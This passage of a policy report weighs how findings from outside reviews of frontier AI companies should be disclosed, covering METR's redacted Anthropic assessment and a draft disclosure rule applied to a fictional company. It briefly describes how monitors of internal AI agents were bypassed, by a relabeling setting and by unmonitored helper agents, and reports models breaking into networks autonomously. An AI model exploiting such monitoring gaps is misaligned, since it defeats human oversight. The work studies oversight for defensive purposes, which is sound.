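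Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and it requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers beginning in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to do so. The audits should give independent auditors a regular chance to record findings, but they will help outsiders only to the extent that outsiders can read the results. The PCAOB's reports on audit firms show how much can depend on which half of a report is public.

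### The European Union's two versions

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, such as large-scale harm to public health or safety. Companies must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. They must publish a summary of the content they used to train a model, but they do not have to publish safety test results. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive.

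The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies may sign to help show that they comply, commits signatories to giving the AI Office a Model Report before they put a model on the market. The report describes the risks, the tests and the safeguards. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as the signatory's confidentiality obligations allow, and in a way that leaves the evaluators in control of publishing their own findings. The AI Office could therefore read the reviewer's report on Tarn's model, whereas California would require only the company's summary.

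A signatory publishes a summary of its Model Report only if, and only as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Removing instructions for an attack is sensible, but the signatory will usually be the first to judge whether publication is necessary.

The code also sets deadlines for initial incident reports, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. These reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

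| Law or code | What companies publish | What goes to the government |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Risk framework and a report on each new model, with redactions | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use, both exempt from the public-records act |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU's AI Act and Code of Practice | Summary of training content, plus a summary of the Model Report where necessary | Full Model Report and incident reports |

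Under the EU's 2001 regulation on access to documents, the Commission must generally refuse to release a document if doing so would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Exemption 4 in American law has no such exception. A requester in Europe could therefore argue that people need to know about a dangerous model even though publication would hurt Tarn.

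### Proposals in Congress

Three federal proposals would give the US government a larger role in overseeing AI, though none had become law by December 4, 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

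All three would leave stronger state laws in place, so companies would still have to publish what California requires. The new regulator would also build up its own files on dangerous capabilities, and the Freedom of Information Act would apply to those files unless Congress provided otherwise. If Congress relied on Exemption 4 alone, companies could keep many embarrassing findings private, but the regulator might struggle to withhold a dangerous method that had no commercial value.

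## What outside reviewers of AI companies may publish

Public-records laws apply to a report only after a government receives it. Until then, what an outside reviewer of an AI company may publish depends mostly on its agreement with the company. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced new terms for reviewers in the fall of 2026. The first hard test of such terms came on November 5, when the nonprofit METR published an assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the best evidence for them.

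METR studies the risks and abilities of advanced AI models. According to its home page, it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The companies also give it access to models and tokens, the units of text that developers normally charge for.

Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged in the accord to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. This is weaker than a pledge to let them publish, because a company could arguably meet that pledge by hiring a reviewer whose reports stay inside the company, as INPO's stay inside the nuclear industry.

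### Anthropic's terms

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff the kind of access an employee has. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to let such reviewers see about as much as its own risk-assessment teams do.

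*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR will publish its results and that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions of sensitive information. With a veto, a company could suppress an unfavorable report without outsiders knowing it existed. If it can only redact, it has to allow the conclusion to be published, though it may remove so much of the evidence that readers can't tell whether the conclusion is right.

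Anthropic's other reviewers get less access and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio, which works on biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic is also in early talks with several more organizations. Tighter limits may make sense for SecureBio, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a dangerous experiment could help someone repeat it. But readers can't assume that every outside reviewer of Anthropic is as free to publish as METR.

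METR set out its own approach to transparency on October 14, the day before Anthropic's announcement. Under this approach, METR may tell readers whether the company redacted anything and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. A lawyer had asked for a similar notice at FINRA in 2013, but the SEC did not require one.

Suppose METR concludes from four tests that a model is safe, and the company removes three of the tests from the published report. Readers would think METR had relied on a single test and might dismiss the conclusion as careless, unless the report included a notice of the removal. With the notice, they would know that METR had more evidence and that they were trusting its judgment of tests they could not see.

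METR also restricts what its own staff can see. METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. This presumably makes companies more willing to share secrets, but it leaves fewer colleagues who can check the work.

### OpenAI's terms

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

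Almost everything a reviewer learns inside a company could count as confidential. If OpenAI defined "confidential" as the Supreme Court did in the food-stamp case, to mean whatever a firm customarily keeps private, it could remove nearly all of the evidence from a reviewer's report.

Delaying publication is easiest to justify when the company can fix the fault. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities in the version in use up to July 21. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, though METR has not verified this. Publishing the details before the patch would have shown people how to get around the monitoring.

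OpenAI can only request a delay, so a reviewer may refuse. But a reviewer that hopes to be invited back may find it hard to say no.

| Reviewer | Access | What the company can do to a report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | Require narrow redactions, but not veto |
| Anthropic's other reviewers | Less than METR's | Limit publication more than it can with METR |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | An agreed scope for each | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

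### More access, more to redact

Companies had less to redact when reviewers mainly ran their own tests. OpenAI arranged for outside groups to test GPT-5, released in 2025, for such things as its skill at cyberattacks and its tendency to deceive. METR redacted parts of its report on the model. METR's Lucas Sato wrote on the forum LessWrong that the redactions covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's written reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of this had affected METR's conclusions.

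In early 2026, METR began studying companies as well as models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the public report included non-public facts only if the company approved them. If a company instead has a right to redact, it has to pick out each passage it wants removed, and METR can then tell readers that it did so.

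The companies have allowed reviewers to publish unfavorable judgments. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research, meaning AI doing the work of building AI. METR wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, among other things, that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and insufficiently detailed questions.

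That case also showed that statements about redaction don't cover evidence a company never included in its report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in its February report. But the report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had only summarized, including the survey and its internal tests, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

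### What METR concluded about Anthropic

The November assessment examined how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. If models do more and more of the work of building their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before the company or anyone else is prepared for them.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access exceeded METR's expectations, though Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

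Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, such as programming problems with a clear right answer. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR plotted each model's score against time. It included models Anthropic never released, which it dated by when most employees got access to them. After October 2025, the scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before.

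The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it reflected only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how task difficulty was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fit the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, possibly because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

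METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considered the central finding significant and noted that METR had found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

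### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about redactions. METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, which went beyond the narrow redactions described in its October announcement. However, METR had started work two months before that announcement, so the case may not show how Anthropic will use the newer terms.

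A table in the assessment lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. The items it could not discuss include key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that the table and its notes in the text covered every redaction important to its conclusions. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

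The table shows which conclusions readers can check. They can dispute METR's view of the benchmark index, because METR published its estimates and the range of alternatives, but not its view of what might soon slow Anthropic down. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it all together. The public has heard only METR's interpretation, and another capable reviewer could have read the same files and disagreed.

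Some weaker evidence was still published. In informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions to vote on how much AI was helping them. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A programmer who prepares an experiment in an hour instead of a day might still wait a week for computing time, so faster individual work may not speed up the research as much. But readers can see only the poll, not the measurements that led METR to believe a much smaller figure.

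According to Brinsa, METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". News coverage adds to the problem because short conclusions are repeated more widely than their qualifications. For example, AP (2026) reported in a one-sentence summary that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but didn't mention that the estimate concerned well-specified tasks.

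Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, had explained in September why relying on a reviewer's judgment is especially risky here. An accountant can certify a company's books without publishing every receipt because accountants broadly agree on how to check them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) pointed out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and argued that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to depend on judgments they can't check. If METR's method had a flaw, an outside statistician might find it, but only with the data.

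### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company benefits from keeping its methods from competitors, but this is also a serious reason for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that it was, and called on the industry to slow down. If the assessment had explained which change removed a bottleneck in training, every other developer could have copied it, which would have increased the pace of AI that the report was meant to warn about.

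This is an unusual information hazard because the people who might misuse the information are other companies doing legal research. The argument for confidentiality is strongest for methods and weaker for numbers such as Anthropic's overall rate of algorithmic progress. A competitor would learn from that rate that faster progress was possible, but not how to achieve it. Knowing the rate can still help if it leads the competitor to spend more on an approach it had been ready to abandon.

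Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its policy on scaling up models safely, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that Anthropic had commercial reasons to keep the details private and that competitors could have used them to speed up their own work. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

Outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions protected the public from faster development and how many only protected Anthropic's business. METR recorded the company's explanation without endorsing it. Anthropic made the final decision on what to redact, whereas FERC can overrule a utility that wants a violation kept secret.

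The company has published some measurements of how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. These help, but the company chose what to measure, and it plans to have outside reviewers monitor the measurements.

### Two versions of one risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a public version and a private one, and METR read both. In the public version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less definite in the private version. It put its central estimate just below 2 and suspected that even this was too high, but also wrote, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

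METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR thought describing this as roughly two would have been more informative than Anthropic's description of it as less than two.

The difference matters because Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research appears to be that same factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

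The public wording was defensible because Anthropic's best estimate was below two, but it left out the company's uncertainty. It is hard to see how learning that Anthropic was unsure could have helped a competitor build a better model. The August report therefore supports a distinction between redacting methods and redacting uncertainty, which the companies' terms don't make clearly.

METR's later estimates suggest that the call was close. If the pace of improvement doubled and AI was responsible for 80 percent of the increase, then AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. This rough calculation describes October, not July. Given METR's wide range of uncertainty, Anthropic could reasonably be placed on either side of the line.

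The review is the best evidence so far that a reviewer with private access can help the public even when most of the data stays secret. Nobody outside Anthropic could have compared the two versions without seeing the private one. METR published the comparison, including the figure of 1.97, which let readers of the August report correct their impression of it. But they had to wait until November, nearly four months after the date of the models in question. Brinsa argues that such delays become more serious as models help build their successors, because a company may have moved on to a new generation before the public hears about the last one.

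### What a right to publish doesn't protect

A company that controls what a reviewer examines can prevent a finding without redacting anything. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check midway through the assessment. METR told readers about the change, but it had not reached a conclusion it could publish. METR has therefore still not confirmed Anthropic's own figures on computing power.

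The company also decides whether to invite the reviewer back. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access. The Los Angeles inspectors who protected restaurants' grades had less reason to be lenient, since no restaurant could cancel their next visit.

Reviewers can also have personal ties to the companies they review. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

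Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Amodei had compared METR's role to that of government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objected that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, that METR has too few staff, and that the two organizations are too close socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to decline the audit.

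The comparison with banks overstates METR's power, because a bank can't turn away its government examiners. But METR is freer to speak publicly than American bank examiners, whose reports are generally confidential.

The November reports, which came out after Gyges wrote, count somewhat against the harshest version of the criticism. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold and told readers how much evidence the company had removed. But METR also agreed that the risk was low, so Anthropic could accept the disagreement without stopping any of its work. It would be a harder test if METR concluded that a model Anthropic was about to release was too dangerous.

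### A government institute announces a dangerous capability

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a dangerous-capability finding about two OpenAI models in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network where testers can safely watch an attack. Both models broke into the institute's hardest range, which simulates a company network, without human help in every run they completed.

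The institute published several details that help readers judge how serious this was. The network was hardened, and nobody had planted a way in for the models. Both models did original security research during their attacks. Successful attacks were also typically cheap, with a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April.

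The institute also reported facts that make the result less alarming. It had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no active defenders who might have noticed and stopped the intrusion. A setup error had also given the models more initial access than intended. Whether a report mentions such an error, and how prominently, could depend on whether its writer wants to impress readers or play down the result. The institute still concluded that the test supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for the models' cyber abilities.

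A hospital's head of security could take these results to the board and ask for a larger budget. A criminal would learn that the models were worth stealing or misusing, but OpenAI's rating already suggested that. The results above don't include the weaknesses the models found or the commands they used, and the criminal would need both to repeat the attack. If the models found flaws in software that real companies use, the software's makers would need private notice and time to write patches, as in Project Zero's policy.

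The two reports relied on different kinds of evidence, so they don't show that government reviewers are more open than nonprofits. The institute built its own network and counted how often the models got in. It could publish the success rate, the cost and its own mistake without revealing how OpenAI trained anything. METR was studying the inside of a company, so its best evidence was information Anthropic had produced and wanted to keep private. A government reviewer asking the same question would have needed the same files, and might have had to promise to protect them.

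The institute presumably also needs a developer's cooperation to test a model with its safeguards off, so it may share some of METR's worry about losing access.

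## Writing a disclosure rule for findings on dangerous AI capabilities

The UK AI Security Institute chose what to publish about OpenAI's models, while Anthropic chose what METR could publish about Anthropic. A written rule would settle such questions before either side knows which answer will suit it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one company's safety policy gave too little detail about when the company would redact the evaluations it had promised to publish. The policy also did not commit the company to alerting the authorities if a model crossed a critical threshold.

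### Why capability findings are different

Larkfield could stop its broker's trades, and Cedar Bend could reset its valves. An AI company may have no similar fix, because a model may be good at writing attack programs for the same reason it is good at programming, so removing one skill could damage the other.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes several ways true information can do harm. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. For instance, others are more likely to build a nuclear bomb once they know it is possible. An attention hazard comes from pointing out a danger that is already public, because this saves an attacker from searching through many other options.

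A report on an AI model can create data, idea and attention hazards. The prompts and commands used to break into a test network are a data hazard. The bare result is an idea hazard if a rival developer learns from it that a certain ability is within reach, and an attention hazard if thieves learn from it whose model is worth stealing. The bare result does more harm the more surprising it is. Since the UK institute's December announcement, attackers would learn little from hearing that another leading model can break into company networks, but they would learn much more from the first report of an ability that nobody had expected to see for years.

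Outsiders may still need the conclusion to protect themselves. A hospital that hears of the danger can disconnect old machines and practice restoring its files from backups, without knowing how the model works.

Secrecy also loses value over time. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) points out that later developers can match today's most powerful models at a much lower cost. Bostrom similarly suggested that a country may be unable to keep weapons secrets more than about one generation ahead of its enemies. A rule that keeps findings confidential should therefore specify when confidentiality ends.

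### Proposals for coordinated disclosure

The 2024 proposal adapts the procedure researchers use to report software flaws. A finder, such as a company's own tester or an outside reviewer, reports a dangerous capability to a coordinator, ideally an office in the US government. The coordinator sorts the reports and sends the serious ones to defenders, meaning anyone who can reduce the harm, including government agencies, AI companies, cyber-security teams and firms that make DNA to order. Defenders get as much time as possible to prepare before the public learns of the capability.

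In the proposal's invented example, a company discovers partway through training that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, which passes the report to the federal cyber-security agency. The agency checks the result and alerts the National Security Council. The company tightens its security, and over the following months agencies use the model to find and patch weaknesses. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve very little.

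The story depends on a year's head start, no leaks and quick repairs. One maker writes the patch for an ordinary software flaw, but here thousands of hospitals and water utilities might have to change their systems, and many would be slow. The proposal is based on interviews with 66 experts, not on a trial of the system.

The interviews are more useful for identifying obstacles. Companies feared that the government would leak their trade secrets, and they were unsure whether antitrust law let them compare results with rivals. Nobody was responsible for settling disagreements between reviewers and companies about how serious a finding was. Many experts also complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions may lead a company to send the coordinator everything or almost nothing.

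People who find dangerous capabilities also need protection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 proposal by Longpre and others to shield researchers who test models in good faith from lawsuits and account suspensions. It suggests that companies include similar protection in their contracts with reviewers. This would make it safer to report a finding, but it wouldn't determine who should read the report.

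*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the full report to the company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators. Other employees and relevant agencies could get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary, along with the auditor's statement that it is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. Some of the contributors work for organizations that review AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing. The plan bases disclosure more on how much each reader can be trusted than on how dangerous the information is, so the public summary could omit a missed deadline as well as an attack method.

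### Four candidate rules

Companies would be most willing to admit reviewers if findings stayed confidential to the firm, and this option carries the lowest risk of a leak. INPO's record shows that a demanding reviewer can work this way, but its members face pressure from an insurer, from one another and from a regulator that inspects the same plants. An AI company that received a bad private report might face none of these pressures, and the hospital would get no warning. Announcing only that a review took place could make matters worse because, as Charnock and colleagues note, people might take the company's participation as proof that its practices were adequate.

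Sharing findings with peers and the government works best when a small number of capable defenders can act quickly. Other developers can check whether their own models have the same ability. However, AI companies are rivals in a way that nuclear plants are not, and a competitor could learn from a finding what to build next. A government might also use the ability for its own attacks instead of helping everyone patch the weaknesses. The 2024 proposal suggests that the United States could credibly signal that it has no such plans, but people who don't know about the finding can't ask for that assurance.

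Publishing everything would let other researchers repeat the tests and catch mistakes, and every hospital would learn of the findings at the same time. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that officials with access to secrets gain status from them and therefore exaggerate the danger of openness. Kantrowitz thought that openness in peacetime would produce better results, even for military strength. But nobody can take back a working attack method once it is public. Full publication is easiest to defend when the reviewer finds no dangerous abilities, or only ones that publicly downloadable models already have.

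The remaining option is to split the report by content. Attackers gain most from the methods, while hospitals mostly need the conclusion, so a reviewer can often inform hospitals without helping attackers. The UK institute did this when it published success rates and costs without the commands. The main objection is that someone has to decide what to withhold. A company may call an embarrassing fact a method to keep it confidential, and facts that are harmless separately may help an attacker when combined, as FERC's staff argued when they withheld the names of utilities. These problems are serious, but a good rule can reduce them by specifying who decides what to withhold and who can overrule that decision.

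### A draft of the split rule

The reviewer and the company should agree on a scale before testing starts, so that neither can redefine "dangerous" afterward. A scale for cyber-attacks might have four levels. At level 1, the model explains attacks that are already public. At level 2, it helps trained attackers work faster. At level 3, it lets an untrained person break into an ordinary company network, and at level 4 it breaks into a hardened network by itself. The draft rule applies to levels 3 and 4.

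Day 0 is the day a second member of the reviewer's staff confirms the result. Appeals go to a panel of three people with no financial ties to the company or the reviewer. An outside body draws them at random from a roster, as in some of FINRA's expungement cases. The panel has seven days to decide. If it misses that deadline, a disputed method stays out of the public report and a disputed breach goes in, because the reviewer can correct a mistaken accusation but can't make a published method secret again.

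| Part of the report | Who receives it, and when | What the public learns | Who decides on redactions | Who hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Company on Day 0; government coordinator by Day 3; makers of any flawed software by Day 3 | The type of test, with a yearly review of whether to release more | Reviewer, with advice from the coordinator | Panel, in private |
| Capability level | Company on Day 0; coordinator by Day 3; defenders by Day 7; public by Day 30 | The level, success rate, cost, test conditions and uncertainty | Reviewer; the coordinator can delay publication once, by up to 30 days | Panel |
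| Safeguard weakness | Company on Day 0; coordinator by Day 3; public after the repair or 30 days after the company learns of it, whichever comes first | Before the repair, that a weakness exists and how serious it is; afterward, how it worked | Reviewer, after hearing from the company | Panel |
| Breach of the company's commitments | Company on Day 0; its board and the coordinator by Day 3; public by Day 30 | The promise, what happened and the company's reply | Reviewer; the company can correct facts but not remove the breach | Panel, before publication |
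| Staff interviews | The reviewer's team only | How many people the reviewer interviewed and how it used what they said | Reviewer, after consulting the person interviewed | Panel, without names |

The methods include the prompts, the tools, the steps of the attack and the test questions. Brundage and colleagues warn that in sensitive fields such as biology, even the questions and answer keys may be unsafe to publish. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that companies redact sensitive information that isn't core to an evaluation's results. That test is useful here because readers need to know that the model took over a network, but not what it typed. Because Exemption 4 protects business secrets better than dangerous ones, federal officials should read the methods at the reviewer's office unless Congress gives such files stronger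 protection.

The company can also ask the reviewer to remove business secrets. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting a company redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavorable. "Commercially sensitive" is the risky category because any bad result could hurt sales, so the draft rule limits it to passages that would help a competitor build or train a model.

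The reviewer always publishes the capability level along with their uncertainty about it, because Anthropic's August report showed how much a summary can lose when it omits the uncertainty. The 30-day wait gives a head start only to defenders the coordinator can reach. Suppose 1,000 hospitals are at risk and the coordinator has secure contacts at 200. Waiting helps those 200 prepare but leaves the other 800 unaware. If the coordinator had far fewer contacts, publishing within days would be better. If someone steals the model, or the company is about to release it, the reviewer publishes the level at once.

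Safeguard weaknesses suit conditional release because companies can often repair them quickly. Charnock and colleagues describe two that METR found in the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In one, changing a single setting relabeled an agent's activity so that it bypassed the monitor. In the other, a bug left some helper agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours of the discovery. If a company can't repair a weakness, it must restrict the model by the deadline instead, for example by limiting who can use it. The details then stay confidential for as long as they would help an attacker.

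A breach of the company's own commitments is the part most like a FINRA case, because the company made a written promise, the reviewer can compare it with what happened, and the company deserves a chance to reply. Publishing the breach might show thieves which system is unprotected, so the reviewer can leave out that detail until the company has fixed the problem. The reviewer should also write up the breach separately from the technical findings, because an ordinary violation can stay secret when it shares a document with a sensitive one, as NERC's combined notices show.

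Interviews get the strongest protection because staff have more to fear from their employer than from the public. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to places reviewers can't see. The reviewer should therefore treat a remark as a lead and look for records that confirm it. Before each interview, the reviewer should also tell staff that a court could order it to hand over its notes, and that it would report a crime or an immediate threat to life.

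### The rule applied to Tarn

Tarn, the fictional AI company, has an unreleased model that its staff already use. Tarn promised publicly that by March 31 it would monitor everything the model's agents did on the company's computers. A reviewer with access like an employee's starts work in April.

**Day 0, April 12.** The reviewer asks engineers with no security training to take over a practice copy of a hospital's network. They succeed in 8 of 10 attempts with the model's help and in none of 10 without it, which puts the model at level 3. The reviewer's colleague repeats the test and confirms the result. The model has also found a previously unknown flaw in Marl, an invented backup program that many hospitals use. The reviewer checks Tarn's logs and finds that the promised monitor isn't running. In an interview, an engineer says that managers moved her team to another project in February.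 That evening, the reviewer tells Tarn's head of safety about the test, the flaw and the monitor, but not about the interview. Tarn limits access to the model to 12 named employees.

On day 1, the reviewer reports the flaw to Marl's maker, which has 90 days to patch it. The maker doesn't learn which model found the flaw.

On **day 3**, the government coordinator receives the capability level, the test results and the finding about the monitor. The coordinator's technical staff read the methods at the reviewer's office. Tarn's board gets the same findings, so its members can't later claim that management didn't tell them.

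On day 7, the coordinator warns the security teams at 200 hospitals that an unreleased model can help an untrained person take over a network like theirs. It advises them to disconnect their backups from the main network. It also tells two other AI developers the capability level and the type of test, so that they can check their own models. It doesn't name Tarn to either group, though the developers may guess.

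On day 10, Tarn receives a draft of the public notice. Five days later, it asks the reviewer to remove the name of a training technique, a list of the software on the practice network, the success rate and the missed deadline. The reviewer agrees to remove the technique's name because it could help a competitor, and the software list because it could help an attacker, but keeps the success rate and the missed deadline.

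On Day 17, Tarn appeals, arguing that the success rate and the missed deadline are commercially sensitive. On Day 24, the panel rules that both must stay in the report, since no competitor could use them to build a model. Until the monitor works, the panel lets the reviewer withhold which computers lack monitoring.

On Day 26 (May 8), Tarn turns on the monitor, 38 days late. The reviewer tests it the next day and finds that it misses helper agents. Tarn has until Day 57 to fix this new weakness.

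On day 30, a public notice names Tarn and gives the capability level, both success rates and the missed deadline. It states that the reviewer had switched off the model's safeguards, that nobody was defending the practice network, and that with only 10 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49 to 94 percent. It also states that the monitor still has a serious gap, without describing it, and that two redactions didn't affect the conclusions. Tarn's reply appears alongside the notice. The 800 hospitals that weren't on the coordinator's list can now start to prepare, 23 days after the others.

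On day 41, Tarn closes the gap. The reviewer confirms the repair two days later and publishes an account of how the gap worked so that other companies can check their own monitors.

On **day 60**, Marl's maker issues a patch. The reviewer waits another 30 days for hospitals to install it before publishing the technical details of the flaw. The prompts that led the model to the flaw stay confidential.

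**Day 90.** The reviewer publishes a longer report, in line with Charnock and colleagues' recommendation of detailed reports at least quarterly. The report says that the reviewer interviewed 14 people, and it attributes the late monitor to staffing decisions. It cites Tarn's personnel records, which the reviewer checked after the engineer's remark, because citing her interview might let her managers identify her. Tarn publishes a list of the recommendations it will follow and its reasons for declining the rest.

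### Assumptions that could change the rule

The 30-day deadline is based on the assumption that a bare result gives attackers and rivals little help. That seems reasonable for cyber-attacks in late 2026, because the UK institute has already published more than Tarn's reviewer would. The assumption could be wrong for an unexpected ability, such as finding a much easier way to make a dangerous virus. In that case, the coordinator should be able to ask the panel for repeated extensions, each with an end date. During an extension, the public might hear only that the reviewer had made a serious finding and told the government.

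Publishing the breach with Tarn's name assumes that staff will keep talking if the reviewer protects them individually. INPO would dispute this, and the evidence is too thin to settle it. The break-even arithmetic suggests that a loss of candor does less harm when a reviewer can find most problems without help from staff, and Tarn's reviewer found the missing monitor in the logs. If interviews turned out to be the main source of such findings and stopped producing them after the first public notice, the rule should give companies a private period to correct a breach before publication. A company that kept its promise a few weeks late would then escape publicity, which would weaken deterrence.

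Reporting early to the government makes sense only if officials will protect the information and use it for defense. If they are likely to leak it, or to save the flaw in Marl for their own attacks, the reviewer should give them the capability level but not the methods, and should contact software makers and hospitals directly. A nonprofit reviewer may not know whom to call at 200 hospitals, so it would need help from the organizations that already share security warnings within each industry.

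The rule also assumes that somebody will respond to the public notice. Tarn's business customers might demand better safeguards, and a regulator might open an investigation. If customers have no good alternative and the regulator has no power over unreleased models, publicity may accomplish as little as it did with the largest audit firms. The rule would then need legal backing, such as a power to stop Tarn's staff from using the model until the monitor works.

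Finally, the rule assumes that Tarn can't leave. Charnock and colleagues doubt that, while reviews are voluntary, companies will agree to let reviewers go to the government. They consider an exit clause, which would let a company block publication of the findings but not of the fact that the review took place. Such a clause might be worth accepting to get reluctant companies started, provided the public also learns when a company has used it. Even then, the company should not be able to block the warning to defenders.

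### How the rule could fail

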